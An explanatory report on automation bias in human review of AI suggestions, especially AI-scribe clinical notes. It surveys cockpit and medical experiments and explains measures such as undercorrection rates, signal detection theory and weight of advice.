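# Automation bias in the human review of AI suggestions

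## What is automation bias when people review machine suggestions?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying how pilots work with cockpit computers. It has since become a concern in ordinary paperwork, because software now drafts clinical notes, police reports and social-care records, or fills in their fields, for a person to approve. In this report, a suggestion is anything a machine gives a person to approve, from a single value to a whole text, and a draft is a suggestion in the form of running text.

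In medicine, for example, software called an ambient AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation that Sebastian Fox and three co-authors used in a study of three commercial scribes. A clinician examines a sore wrist and suggests a thumb spica, a rigid splint that holds the base of the thumb still, but then decides on a wrist brace instead. One scribe's note listed the spica as applied. There was no real patient, and the error came from one product in one encounter, but a clinician in a working clinic could easily face a similar draft that reads well, and have to decide what to do with it while the next patient waits.

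The clinician has three options. To accept the draft is to let it stand unchanged. To edit it is to change part of it, and to reject it is to discard it and write the note some other way. Since the suggestion may be right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes:

| | The reviewer accepts | The reviewer edits or rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The suggestion is right** | Right accepted: a correct entry goes into the record with little effort | Right changed: the reviewer spends effort and may introduce an error |
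| **The suggestion is wrong** | Wrong accepted: the error goes into the record under the reviewer's name | Wrong corrected: the review has caught the error |

Signing the wrist note as it stands is a case of "wrong accepted", the outcome that automation bias makes more likely. The top row matters too, because a reviewer who rejected every suggestion would let no errors through but would make the software useless. Researchers measure over-acceptance by counting how often each outcome occurs. The table slightly simplifies real reviews, since a clinician might notice the spica and replace it with a brace but type the wrong hand, leaving the note still wrong.

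Requiring a person to review the output does not guarantee that errors will be caught. Fortune (2025) reported on a misdiagnosed patient in the UK whose record contained factual errors from an AI tool. Tools of this kind require a clinician to review the output before it enters the record, but the errors appear to have got through anyway.

### The cockpit experiments

Research on automation bias began with pilots whose aircraft had taken over much of the calculating and fault-finding. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described the bias as the errors that follow when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). They had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make commission errors, by acting on a wrong machine output such as a false alarm, or omission errors, by failing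 to act because the machine flagged nothing.

People also miss things when they work without automation, so an omission error may not be the machine's fault. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, addressed this by comparing people who had an automated aid with people who didn't. Eighty students did a simplified flight task on a computer. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges for readings in the red zone, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Over eight trials there were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, gave a wrong instruction on another six, and was right on the remaining 88. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

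Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to flag, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although a gauge in front of them showed the correct information.

Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The gain came from the 88 events on which the aid was right. On the other twelve, subtraction gives about 5.6 correct responses with the aid and 11.8 without it. So the aid improved the total but made people much less accurate when it failed. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the harm the errors cause, which is none for a missed button press in a laboratory but may be serious for a wrong drug in a patient's record.

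The aided students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. They put it at about 82%, when it was right 94% of the time on each of the two counts they had to estimate, so blind faith does not explain the result very well.

These participants were students using a joystick for course credit, a very different situation from a professional reviewing a document. But professionals also show automation bias. In one simulator study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the power to idle.

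Skitka also tested some remedies, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding a second crew member made no detectable difference to either kind of error. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid, or telling people in training that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under the usual training, but did not reduce omission errors. A modest benefit from a second person could go undetected in an experiment of this size, but the results give little support to the common hope that adding a second person will solve the problem.

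### Complacency, anchoring and algorithm aversion

Several neighbouring ideas get mixed up with automation bias, and they call for different remedies.

Complacency means paying too little attention to a machine because one regards it as reliable. Complacent people detect the machine's failures less often than they would if they were doing the job by hand. In a 2010 review of research on complacency and automation bias, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that the two overlap heavily and may be expressions of the same thing. An omission error, for instance, fits either description. Complacency can still be identified by whether the person checked less than the task called for, regardless of the machine's output. A clinician who signs twenty correct notes without reading them has been complacent each time, without making an error. Another clinician who reads the line about the spica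 closely, half remembers the brace, and defers to the software shows automation bias without any lack of attention.

Anchoring is the pull of a first figure or statement, from any source, on a later judgement. If a dose scribbled by a colleague would shift the reviewer's estimate as far as the same dose in a machine's draft, the effect is anchoring. If the dose has a stronger pull because it came from software, automation bias is also present. Anchoring can affect reviewers even when they reject a suggestion. For example, if a draft says 40 milligrams and the true dose is 20, a clinician who is sure that 40 is too high might still correct it only to 30, partly because the rejected figure pulled their estimate upward.

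Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. People show it when they reject machine advice that is better than their own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) demonstrated it in five studies. In the first, 361 people forecast how well business students had done on their course. Some first saw 15 rounds of results from a statistical model, some from their own forecasts, some from both, and some from neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus over ten more rounds. The model was the better forecaster in all five studies, but people who had seen it perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it beat the human forecaster.

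People over-trust machines in some studies and shun them in others. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report six experiments in which lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. Experience probably explains part of the difference. Dietvorst and colleagues found that aversion to a model depended on having seen it make mistakes, and they allowed that people without that experience may be quite willing to trust one. The task also matters. Dietvorst's participants made a single deliberate choice between two forecasters, with money at stake. Skitka's students had to respond to one prompt after another while their hands were busy, and they over-relied on the aid despite their low opinion of it.

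In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. This helps when the algorithm is better than its user, but it could be a problem in review, because being able to change a few words may make reviewers more willing to accept the rest of a draft. The experiments tested numerical forecasts, so applying the finding to drafts is conjecture.

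### Bainbridge's argument about monitoring

Well before the cockpit studies, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people might do badly at this kind of work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants, she observed that designers automate whatever they can, often because they consider the human operator unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

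People are poor at monitoring machines. Bainbridge cited laboratory research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she pointed out that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Taking over from the machine is also hard, because it requires skills that fade without practice and usually happens when something unusual has gone wrong.

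Bainbridge's deeper objection was that monitoring an automatic system is "an impossible task" for the operator. The plant uses the system because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether it is doing the job properly. A person cannot follow a fast computer's decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear whether it is good enough to assess the results.

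These points apply only partly to a clinician reviewing a draft. The half-hour limit applies to rare events, and errors in scribe drafts have not been rare. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial products on scripted consultations and found errors in 31 of 44 drafts. The limit should matter more as the software improves and reviewers read one clean note after another. The "impossible task" applies less well, because the clinician was in the room and often knows better than any software what happened there. The remark about the log applies best, because a signature at the foot of a note is about as weak a sign of attention as a column of copied numbers.

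### Why a draft is harder to review than a yes-or-no answer

Most of the classic experiments gave people one piece of advice at a time, such as to press a button or shut off an engine, and they could check it against a gauge. A draft contains many claims, so the four outcomes have to be applied to each claim separately. In one pass over the wrist note, a clinician might accept a correct history, reword a correct examination finding until it is wrong, fix a misspelt drug name and leave the incorrect spica in place. The system will probably log all of that as one edited note.

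A draft is usually right in most places, so the reviewer has to look for individual errors rather than accept or reject the whole draft. The drafts in Biro had an average of 2.9 errors each. If a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching any given error, and the catches are independent, the chance of catching all the errors in a three-error draft is 0.8³, or about 51%. The reviewer would therefore sign a faulty note about half the time.

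The text also gives reviewers little hint of where to look for errors. When something is unclear, an AI scribe resolves the ambiguity without telling the clinician, as Healthcare Dive reported, whereas a human note-taker can ask. The AI's guess then appears in the same confident prose as the rest of the note.

A draft can also have missing facts, which belong in the record but were left out. Of the 127 errors in Biro, 88 were missing facts. The scribe literature tends to call them "omissions", but they are different from the omission errors in the cockpit studies, which are mistakes made by a person rather than defects in a draft. Both can occur together, as when a clinician signs a note that leaves out an allergy because nothing on the screen reminded them of it.

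A clinician reading a draft may recognise a false statement, but to find a missing fact they have to recall the consultation and compare it with the draft, which is harder if they have seen several other patients since. Biro bases this argument on how memory works. The study counted errors in drafts and did not measure how many a busy clinician would overlook, but the reasoning seems sound. It also means that the usual advice to reviewers involves two separate tasks. BMJ Future Health's *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025) tells clinicians to scrutinise plausible-sounding insertions, which they can find by reading carefully, and to check for omitted medications and psychosocial details, which they have to remember from the consultation.

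AI scribes sometimes introduce an error by omitting a single word. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes cases collected by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog. In one, a scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which led the patient to believe they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. In another, the summary left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. Both texts were fluent and had no visible gap, and Healthwatch found that patients are often the ones who notice such errors.

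## How can over-acceptance be measured?

The four outcomes of a review yield two error rates. The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer accepts. The overcorrection rate is the share of correct suggestions that the reviewer wrongly changes or rejects. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, define them as follows:

undercorrection rate = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

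overcorrection rate = correct suggestions changed or rejected ÷ all correct suggestions

An acceptance rate, the share of all suggestions that the reviewer lets stand, is much easier to obtain because nobody has to find out which suggestions were right, but it is close to useless on its own. Suppose that software makes 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them wrong, and that two reviewers each review all of them. For simplicity, assume that every change to a wrong suggestion corrects it.

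| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions changed, out of 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Correct suggestions changed, out of 950 | 20 | 55 |
| Acceptance rate | 940 ÷ 1,000 = 94% | 940 ÷ 1,000 = 94% |
| Undercorrection rate | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% | 45 ÷ 50 = 90% |
| Overcorrection rate | 20 ÷ 950 = 2.1% | 55 ÷ 950 = 5.8% |

Suppose two reviewers each check the same 1,000 AI suggestions, 50 of which are wrong, and each reviewer changes 60. Both accept 94% of the suggestions, but reviewer A misses 10 of the errors and reviewer B misses 45. A reviewer who makes 60 changes might have caught all 50 errors or none of them, so with a 94% acceptance rate, the undercorrection rate (the share of wrong suggestions the reviewer accepts) could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

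Overall accuracy is not a much better measure. B handles 900 of the 1,000 suggestions correctly, or 90%, but someone who accepted every suggestion without reading it would score 95%.

### Sensitivity and the readiness to object

A reviewer can miss fewer errors by objecting to more suggestions, including correct ones. A low undercorrection rate may therefore reflect skill at spotting errors or a general tendency to object. Signal detection theory separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it to study people who oversee AI. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two experiments that apply it to people checking information an AI has extracted.

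In signal detection theory, the reviewer feels some doubt about every suggestion. Wrong suggestions raise more doubt on average, but the amount varies, so some wrong suggestions look fine and some correct ones look odd. The reviewer objects when the doubt passes a certain level, called the criterion. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average doubt about wrong suggestions and the average doubt about correct ones, measured in standard deviations.

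Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas. For review, let H be the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer changes and F the share of correct ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here c is the position of the criterion, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For A, H is 0.80 and F is 0.021, so the z-values are 0.84 and −2.03, d′ is about 2.9 and c is 0.60. For B, H is 0.10 and F is 0.058, so the z-values are −1.28 and −1.57, d′ is about 0.3 and c is 1.43. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell wrong suggestions from correct ones, so B does only slightly better than someone objecting at random.

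When c is 0, the criterion lies halfway between the two averages. A positive value means that the reviewer needs more doubt than this midpoint before objecting. B is more reluctant to object than A, but B's main problem is low sensitivity. With the same d′, B could catch 80% of the errors only by changing about 71% of the correct suggestions, so telling B to be more suspicious would be a poor remedy. The same advice might suit A. If A's criterion moved to 0, A would catch about 46 of the 50 errors instead of 40, but would change about 72 correct suggestions instead of 20.

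Whether that trade is worth making depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give a formula for the best threshold. Leaving out the separate value of correct decisions, it says that a reviewer should object when the evidence is at least this many times likelier to come from a wrong suggestion than from a correct one:

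(share correct ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a needless change ÷ cost of a missed error)

In the example, the first factor is 950 ÷ 50, or 19. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the reviewer should object only when the evidence favours an error by at least 19 to 1. If a missed error is 19 times as harmful as a needless objection, the threshold drops to 1, which corresponds to a c of 0. A wrong dose in a patient's record could easily be that much worse than a needless rewording.

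Wixted's example shows how percent correct can mislead even when a test has equal numbers of both kinds of item. Two people take a face-recognition test and score 84% and 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2.0. The second person scores lower only because they are more willing to say that a face is familiar.

Equal accuracy can also hide a shift in the criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but the people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying a theme was present. Their criteria were 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people working alone.

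Comparing published values requires care because researchers define a "hit" differently. Peh and colleagues define it as an error that the reviewer corrects. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) defines it as correct advice that the person follows, so a positive c there indicates reluctance to take advice, whereas in the example above it indicates reluctance to object to advice.

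The calculation also fails when a reviewer catches every error or none, because z is then infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors, so four catches out of four become 4.5 ÷ 5, or 90%. This correction has a large effect in a short test, and Peh and colleagues recommend estimating sensitivity across several tasks. The simple formulas also assume that doubt varies as much for wrong suggestions as for correct ones, which is often untrue in real data.

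### Negative consultations

An undercorrection rate includes mistakes that the reviewer would have made without the machine. To isolate the harm done by the advice, researchers can record the reviewer's judgement before and after showing the machine's suggestion. A negative consultation occurs when wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement.

Researchers divide the number of negative consultations by different totals, and the choice makes a large difference. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. In about 13% of all cases, the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and people gave way in 20% of those. The AI was wrong in about 23% of cases overall. Per 1,000 cases, that makes 26 negative consultations, which could appear in a report as any of these rates:

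| Denominator | Cases | Rate of negative consultations |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 2.6% |
| Cases in which the machine was wrong | 230 | 11% |
| Cases in which the person was right and the machine was wrong | 130 | 20% |

The 20% rate is the best guide to how easily wrong advice sways people, because a negative consultation could occur only in those 130 cases. The 2.6% rate is a better guide to the total damage, but it falls whenever the AI improves, even if people remain just as easy to sway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reported a rate of about 7% among pathology experts, calculated over all assessments. The comparable figure is therefore 2.6%, and using 20% instead would make the pathology experts' rate look lower when it is actually higher.

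The undercorrection rate in the same 1,000 cases would be about 55%, assuming that people keep an answer when the AI agrees with it. In roughly 100 of the 230 cases in which the AI was wrong, the person had already made the same mistake. In 21% of all cases, the person was wrong and the AI correctly disagreed. People switched in 34% of those, so the advice corrected about 71 judgements per 1,000 cases, compared with the 26 it made wrong.

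People sometimes change their answers without any advice, so a careful study also needs a group that answers twice unaided. The method is hard to use outside experiments because a clinician reviewing a scribe's draft has usually not written their own version first.

### Weight of advice

With numbers, a reviewer can also go part of the way towards a suggestion. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

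weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose a social worker first estimates that a client needs 60 minutes of home help a day, and the software suggests 90. If the social worker settles on 75, the weight given to the advice is (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 0.5. Keeping 60 would give a weight of 0, and adopting 90 would give 1. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, which here would mean a final estimate of 69.

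The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. A very small gap can produce extreme values. If the social worker had started at 89 and finished at 86, the weight would be −3, although the estimate had barely moved. Values also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when people overshoot the advice or move away from it. Researchers often clip such values to 0 or 1, which makes the results tidier but hides those reactions.

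Another version keeps scores between 0 and 1 by ignoring the direction of the change. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final answer and the advice. If the advice is 90 minutes, a social worker who moves toward it, from 60 minutes to 70, gets the same score, one third, as one who moves away from it, from 60 to 30.

A mean weight of 0.5 might come from a group in which everybody moved halfway towards the machine's suggestion, or from one in which half ignored it and half copied it. More importantly for over-acceptance, moving halfway towards a suggestion scores 0.5 whether the suggestion is right or wrong, so researchers have to calculate the weight separately for right and wrong suggestions to learn much about automation bias.

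### Comparing a draft with the final text

A draft has no single number to compare, so researchers measure how much of the text changed. They compare the draft with the final version word by word and mark each word the reviewer inserted, deleted or replaced. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, used this method on real clinical notes, then had people read and classify the marked changes.

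Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn the draft into the final text. Another measure is the share of the draft's words that survive. Both count every word equally, regardless of its effect on the meaning. If a clinician changes "left" to "right" in the draft sentence "No pain in the left knee", the edit distance is one word and five of the six words survive, although the note now describes a different knee. Shortening the original sentence to "Left knee painless" preserves the meaning, but the edit distance is five words and only two words survive.

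Guo and colleagues' coding scheme includes examples of small edits with large consequences. One changes "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to "500 mg". Another adds "likely" before "due to", which turns a stated cause into a suspected one. Either edit would barely change a similarity score for the whole note.

Some researchers have tried to make edit distance reflect effort. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) proposed a measure based on data compression and tested it against the time people took to edit AI answers to accounting questions. Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MindCopilot*, proposed a measure that gives factual corrections more weight than surface changes. In logs of people editing AI text, ordinary character-by-character edit distance had a correlation of 0.59 with editing time, so it accounted for about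 a third of the variation. The correlation was 0.58 for the compression measure and 0.69 for the weighted one.

Even a perfect measure of reviewers' effort would not show how many errors they caught. A reviewer may leave a draft unchanged because it is flawless or because they never read it, and a heavily edited draft may still contain its worst mistake, along with new ones. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) found both missed and added errors when beginners revised AI-drafted descriptions of videos for blind viewers. Most editors left some of the subtle errors in place. One participant rewrote a sentence about fritters with chili sauce and called the sauce ketchup, although the video showed only that it was red.

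Comparing the draft with the final text also can't detect facts missing from both. If the draft omits a patient's allergy and the reviewer doesn't add it, the comparison won't show the omission.

### Finding the errors that reviewers missed

To count missed errors, researchers need to know the right answers independently of the reviewer. One way is to plant errors in the suggestions. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check ten greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the suggestions but presented them as the work of an AI. They had the correct values from an earlier two-step check by experts, and they modelled the planted errors on mistakes that real language models had made with the same kind of table.

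The results depended heavily on the type of error. Participants caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught just 31% of the errors they could recognise only by applying the task's written rules. With the same participants, the undercorrection rate would have been 18% if the study had planted only spelling errors and 69% if it had planted only rule errors. An undercorrection rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the planted errors.

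To plant errors in a whole draft, Peh and colleagues first told a language model to include a falsehood, but the model refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the test. They now let the model write its draft normally and use a separate program to insert unsupported statements or remove relevant facts. They also argue for including true but surprising statements, because a reviewer who objects to everything would get a top score on a test that counts only the errors caught.

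Studies usually plant errors at a much higher rate than reviewers would meet in practice. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a mammography experiment in which 12 of 40 were wrong, and warns against applying its results directly to practice. One reason for the high rates is that, at an error rate of 5%, a reviewer has to work through 1,000 suggestions to meet 50 errors. Even then the estimate is rough, because if the reviewer misses 10 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for their true undercorrection rate runs from about 11% to 33%. The drawback of high error rates is that people who meet an error every few minutes may stay more alert than people who meet one a week, so these experiments could make reviewers look better than they are in routine work.

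The alternative is to check finished records against the source, such as a recording of the consultation. This shows which errors the software actually makes and how often, and it can uncover missing facts. It is slow, and the checker should judge what belongs in the record before seeing the AI's draft, because the draft may mislead the checker in the same way as the reviewer. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who have all seen the same machine suggestion can make their work look better than it is, since they may agree only because they copied the same mistake.

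## How often do people follow wrong advice from a machine?

Published figures range from about 6% to about 80%. The low figures are mostly overturned judgements as a share of all cases, while the high ones are wrong final answers as a share of cases where the machine was wrong. Because these are different measures, the figures contradict each other less than they seem to.

### Two reviews of the earlier research

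Kate Goddard reviewed research on automation bias for a 2012 doctoral thesis and published a shorter version with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt. Out of 13,821 papers, 74 studies met the review's criteria. Four of them recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a computer, and the clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6%, 7%, 8% and 11% of cases. The 11% came from physicians looking things up in electronic resources they had chosen themselves, which is quite different from receiving advice from a machine.

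These percentages are shares of all cases. In the 7% study, clinicians answered 29% of the questions correctly at first, so they changed about a quarter of their correct answers to wrong ones (7 ÷ 29). They still finished with 50% correct, so the computer helped them correct another 28% of cases. The studies also did not control for people changing their minds unprompted.

Goddard pooled four other studies that did have a control group. Three concerned electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that often come with a computer's interpretation, and one concerned nurses checking drug orders. Clinicians who received wrong computer output made the wrong decision 231 times out of 427 (54%), compared with 172 times out of 407 (42%) for those without it. Goddard reports this as a 26% relative increase in risk (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Wrong output therefore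 added about 12 wrong decisions per 100, on top of about 42 that would probably have been wrong anyway.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the research again and found large differences in how studies reported automation bias. Few studies had tested it statistically against a control condition, so no single rate can summarise them. The review also found the bias in single tasks, typically diagnosis, where the machine's output was difficult to check. This challenged the prevailing view that the bias arises only when people do several tasks at once.

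### The mammography experiment

Some of the highest rates come from radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system but in fact simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

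| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, the inexperienced readers got two or three of the 12 right, and the very experienced readers got five or six. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that put the category too high. Dratsch said it was surprising that even highly experienced radiologists were affected, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience but had only five people, so its 45.5% is a rough estimate.

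The middle column of the table shows a second kind of error, which is changing a correct suggestion to a wrong category. Every wrong answer after a correct suggestion is an error of this kind, so the inexperienced readers changed about 20% of the correct suggestions. They also corrected about 20% of the wrong ones. Their d′, a measure of how well a reviewer tells wrong suggestions from right ones, was therefore close to 0, compared with about 0.8 for the very experienced readers. The true values may be higher, because readers could also have changed a wrong suggestion to a different wrong category.

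The 60-point gap among inexperienced readers is probably larger than the drop in accuracy that the wrong suggestions caused. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, and the right ones presumably raised accuracy above what the readers would have managed alone. The 12 mammograms might also have been harder than the rest. *Augmentation or erosion?* also notes that the readings had no clinical consequences.

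A figure from clinical care is lower. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

### Experiments that compare wrong advice with no advice

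Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 Australian medical students in their last two years nine patient scenarios, each with a list of drugs to prescribe, one of which was unsafe for the patient. In three scenarios the prescribing software gave no alerts. In three it correctly warned about the unsafe drug. In the other three it missed the unsafe drug and warned about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them against a drug reference built into the software.

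*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a small eye-tracking study in which ten NHS readers interpreted 60 breast-screening examinations with and without AI prompts. The examinations included some cancers that the AI had failed to mark, which let the study test the effect of a missing prompt.

| Error | Without machine advice | With wrong machine advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision, in the four studies that Goddard pooled | 42% | 54% | 12 points |
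| Prescribing an unsafe drug that the software did not flag (Lyell and colleagues) | 49% | 78% | 29 points |
| Withholding a safe drug that the software wrongly flagged (Lyell and colleagues) | 7% | 64% | 57 points |
| Missing a cancer that the AI did not mark (eye-tracking study, median reader) | 29% | 61% | 32 points |

The students prescribed 78% of the unsafe drugs that the software failed to flag, but they would have prescribed 49% without any alerts. False alerts had a larger effect. The students withheld 64% of the safe drugs that the software wrongly flagged, and nearly all of this was due to the alerts, since they rarely withheld a safe drug without one.

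Correct alerts cut the share of unsafe drugs that students prescribed from 49% to 8%. This 41-point drop is larger than the 29-point rise when the software failed to flag an unsafe drug. If students always behaved this way, alerts would reduce the total number of unsafe prescriptions as long as the software flagged more than about 41% of unsafe drugs. This calculation leaves out the safe drugs that patients wouldn't receive because of false alerts.

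The breast-screening readers apparently searched less carefully when the AI marked nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time. The study had few readers and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Experience protected readers from wrong advice more in a study of brain scans than in the mammography experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers checked 20 cases for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Moderately experienced readers did so in 14 of 30 readings with AI and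 18 without, and very experienced readers in 19 of 30 both with and without AI. With 30 readings in each group, the study cannot rule out a modest effect on experts.

None of these experiments establishes that people defer to machines more than to colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* covers another study, in which physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy suffered to a similar extent under both labels. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* discusses three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which people assessed teachers with the help of a numerical prediction. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, and in the third experiment, civil servants were less likely to. Over-acceptance may therefore be partly a general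 weakness in how people take advice, in which case a confident note from a colleague could mislead a reviewer too.

### Advice from language models

In most of this research, the advice was a category, an alert or a mark on an image. A language model can instead give a diagnosis with a written argument for it, and newer trials have tested how physicians respond to such advice.

In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model at any time. All had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group received the model's normal suggestions. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions for three of the six cases, and that group reasoned less accurately. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial had no untrained group. The trial shows that trained physicians can still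 be misled, but they might have done even worse without the course.

Bad advice can also leave people more confident. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. They felt more confident and found the work easier with the AI, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. A reviewer's certainty is therefore a poor guide to which entries need a second look.

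### Why the figures differ so much

Part of the difference comes from the denominator. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced readers gave a wrong final answer in about 80% of the cases with a wrong suggestion. Only 12 of the 40 cases had a wrong suggestion, so the same mistakes amount to 24% of all cases. If only one suggestion in 20 had been wrong and the readers had followed wrong suggestions just as often, these mistakes would have amounted to 4% of all cases.

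However, people may defer more often to better systems. Goddard found studies in which people monitored a machine less well when it was highly, but not perfectly, reliable. If so, better software would give wrong advice less often, but people would be more likely to follow the wrong advice it did give. People could then follow wrong advice in a smaller share of all cases even as the undercorrection rate rose.

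Whether people commit to an answer before seeing the advice probably matters too. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants interpreted X-ray images and then saw the AI's verdict and a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the areas that influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). These losses are far smaller than those in the mammography experiment, where the suggestion came with the image. But they are net changes, so people who switched from a wrong answer to the right one offset some of those who switched the other way. The two studies also used different images and readers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

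Difficulty probably matters, though the evidence is mixed. Several studies in Goddard's review linked complex tasks or heavy workloads to greater reliance on the machine, but in one, harder trials led people to inspect the data more closely. Lyell and colleagues gave students either six or 17 pieces of information about a patient and found that the added complexity had no effect on automation bias. This was a weak test, because the complex scenarios were hardly any harder. Without alerts, students missed 48% of the unsafe drugs in the complex scenarios and 46% in the simple ones.

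The differences between experience groups are better evidence. When someone can read the scan easily, a wrong suggestion conflicts with what they already see, but a novice has little to compare it with. If this is right, a clinician reviewing a draft should be better at catching a wrong diagnosis in their own specialty than a wrong detail from a field they rarely work in. Reviewers also miss errors in drafts, but the experiments did not test drafts.

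### When people reject good advice

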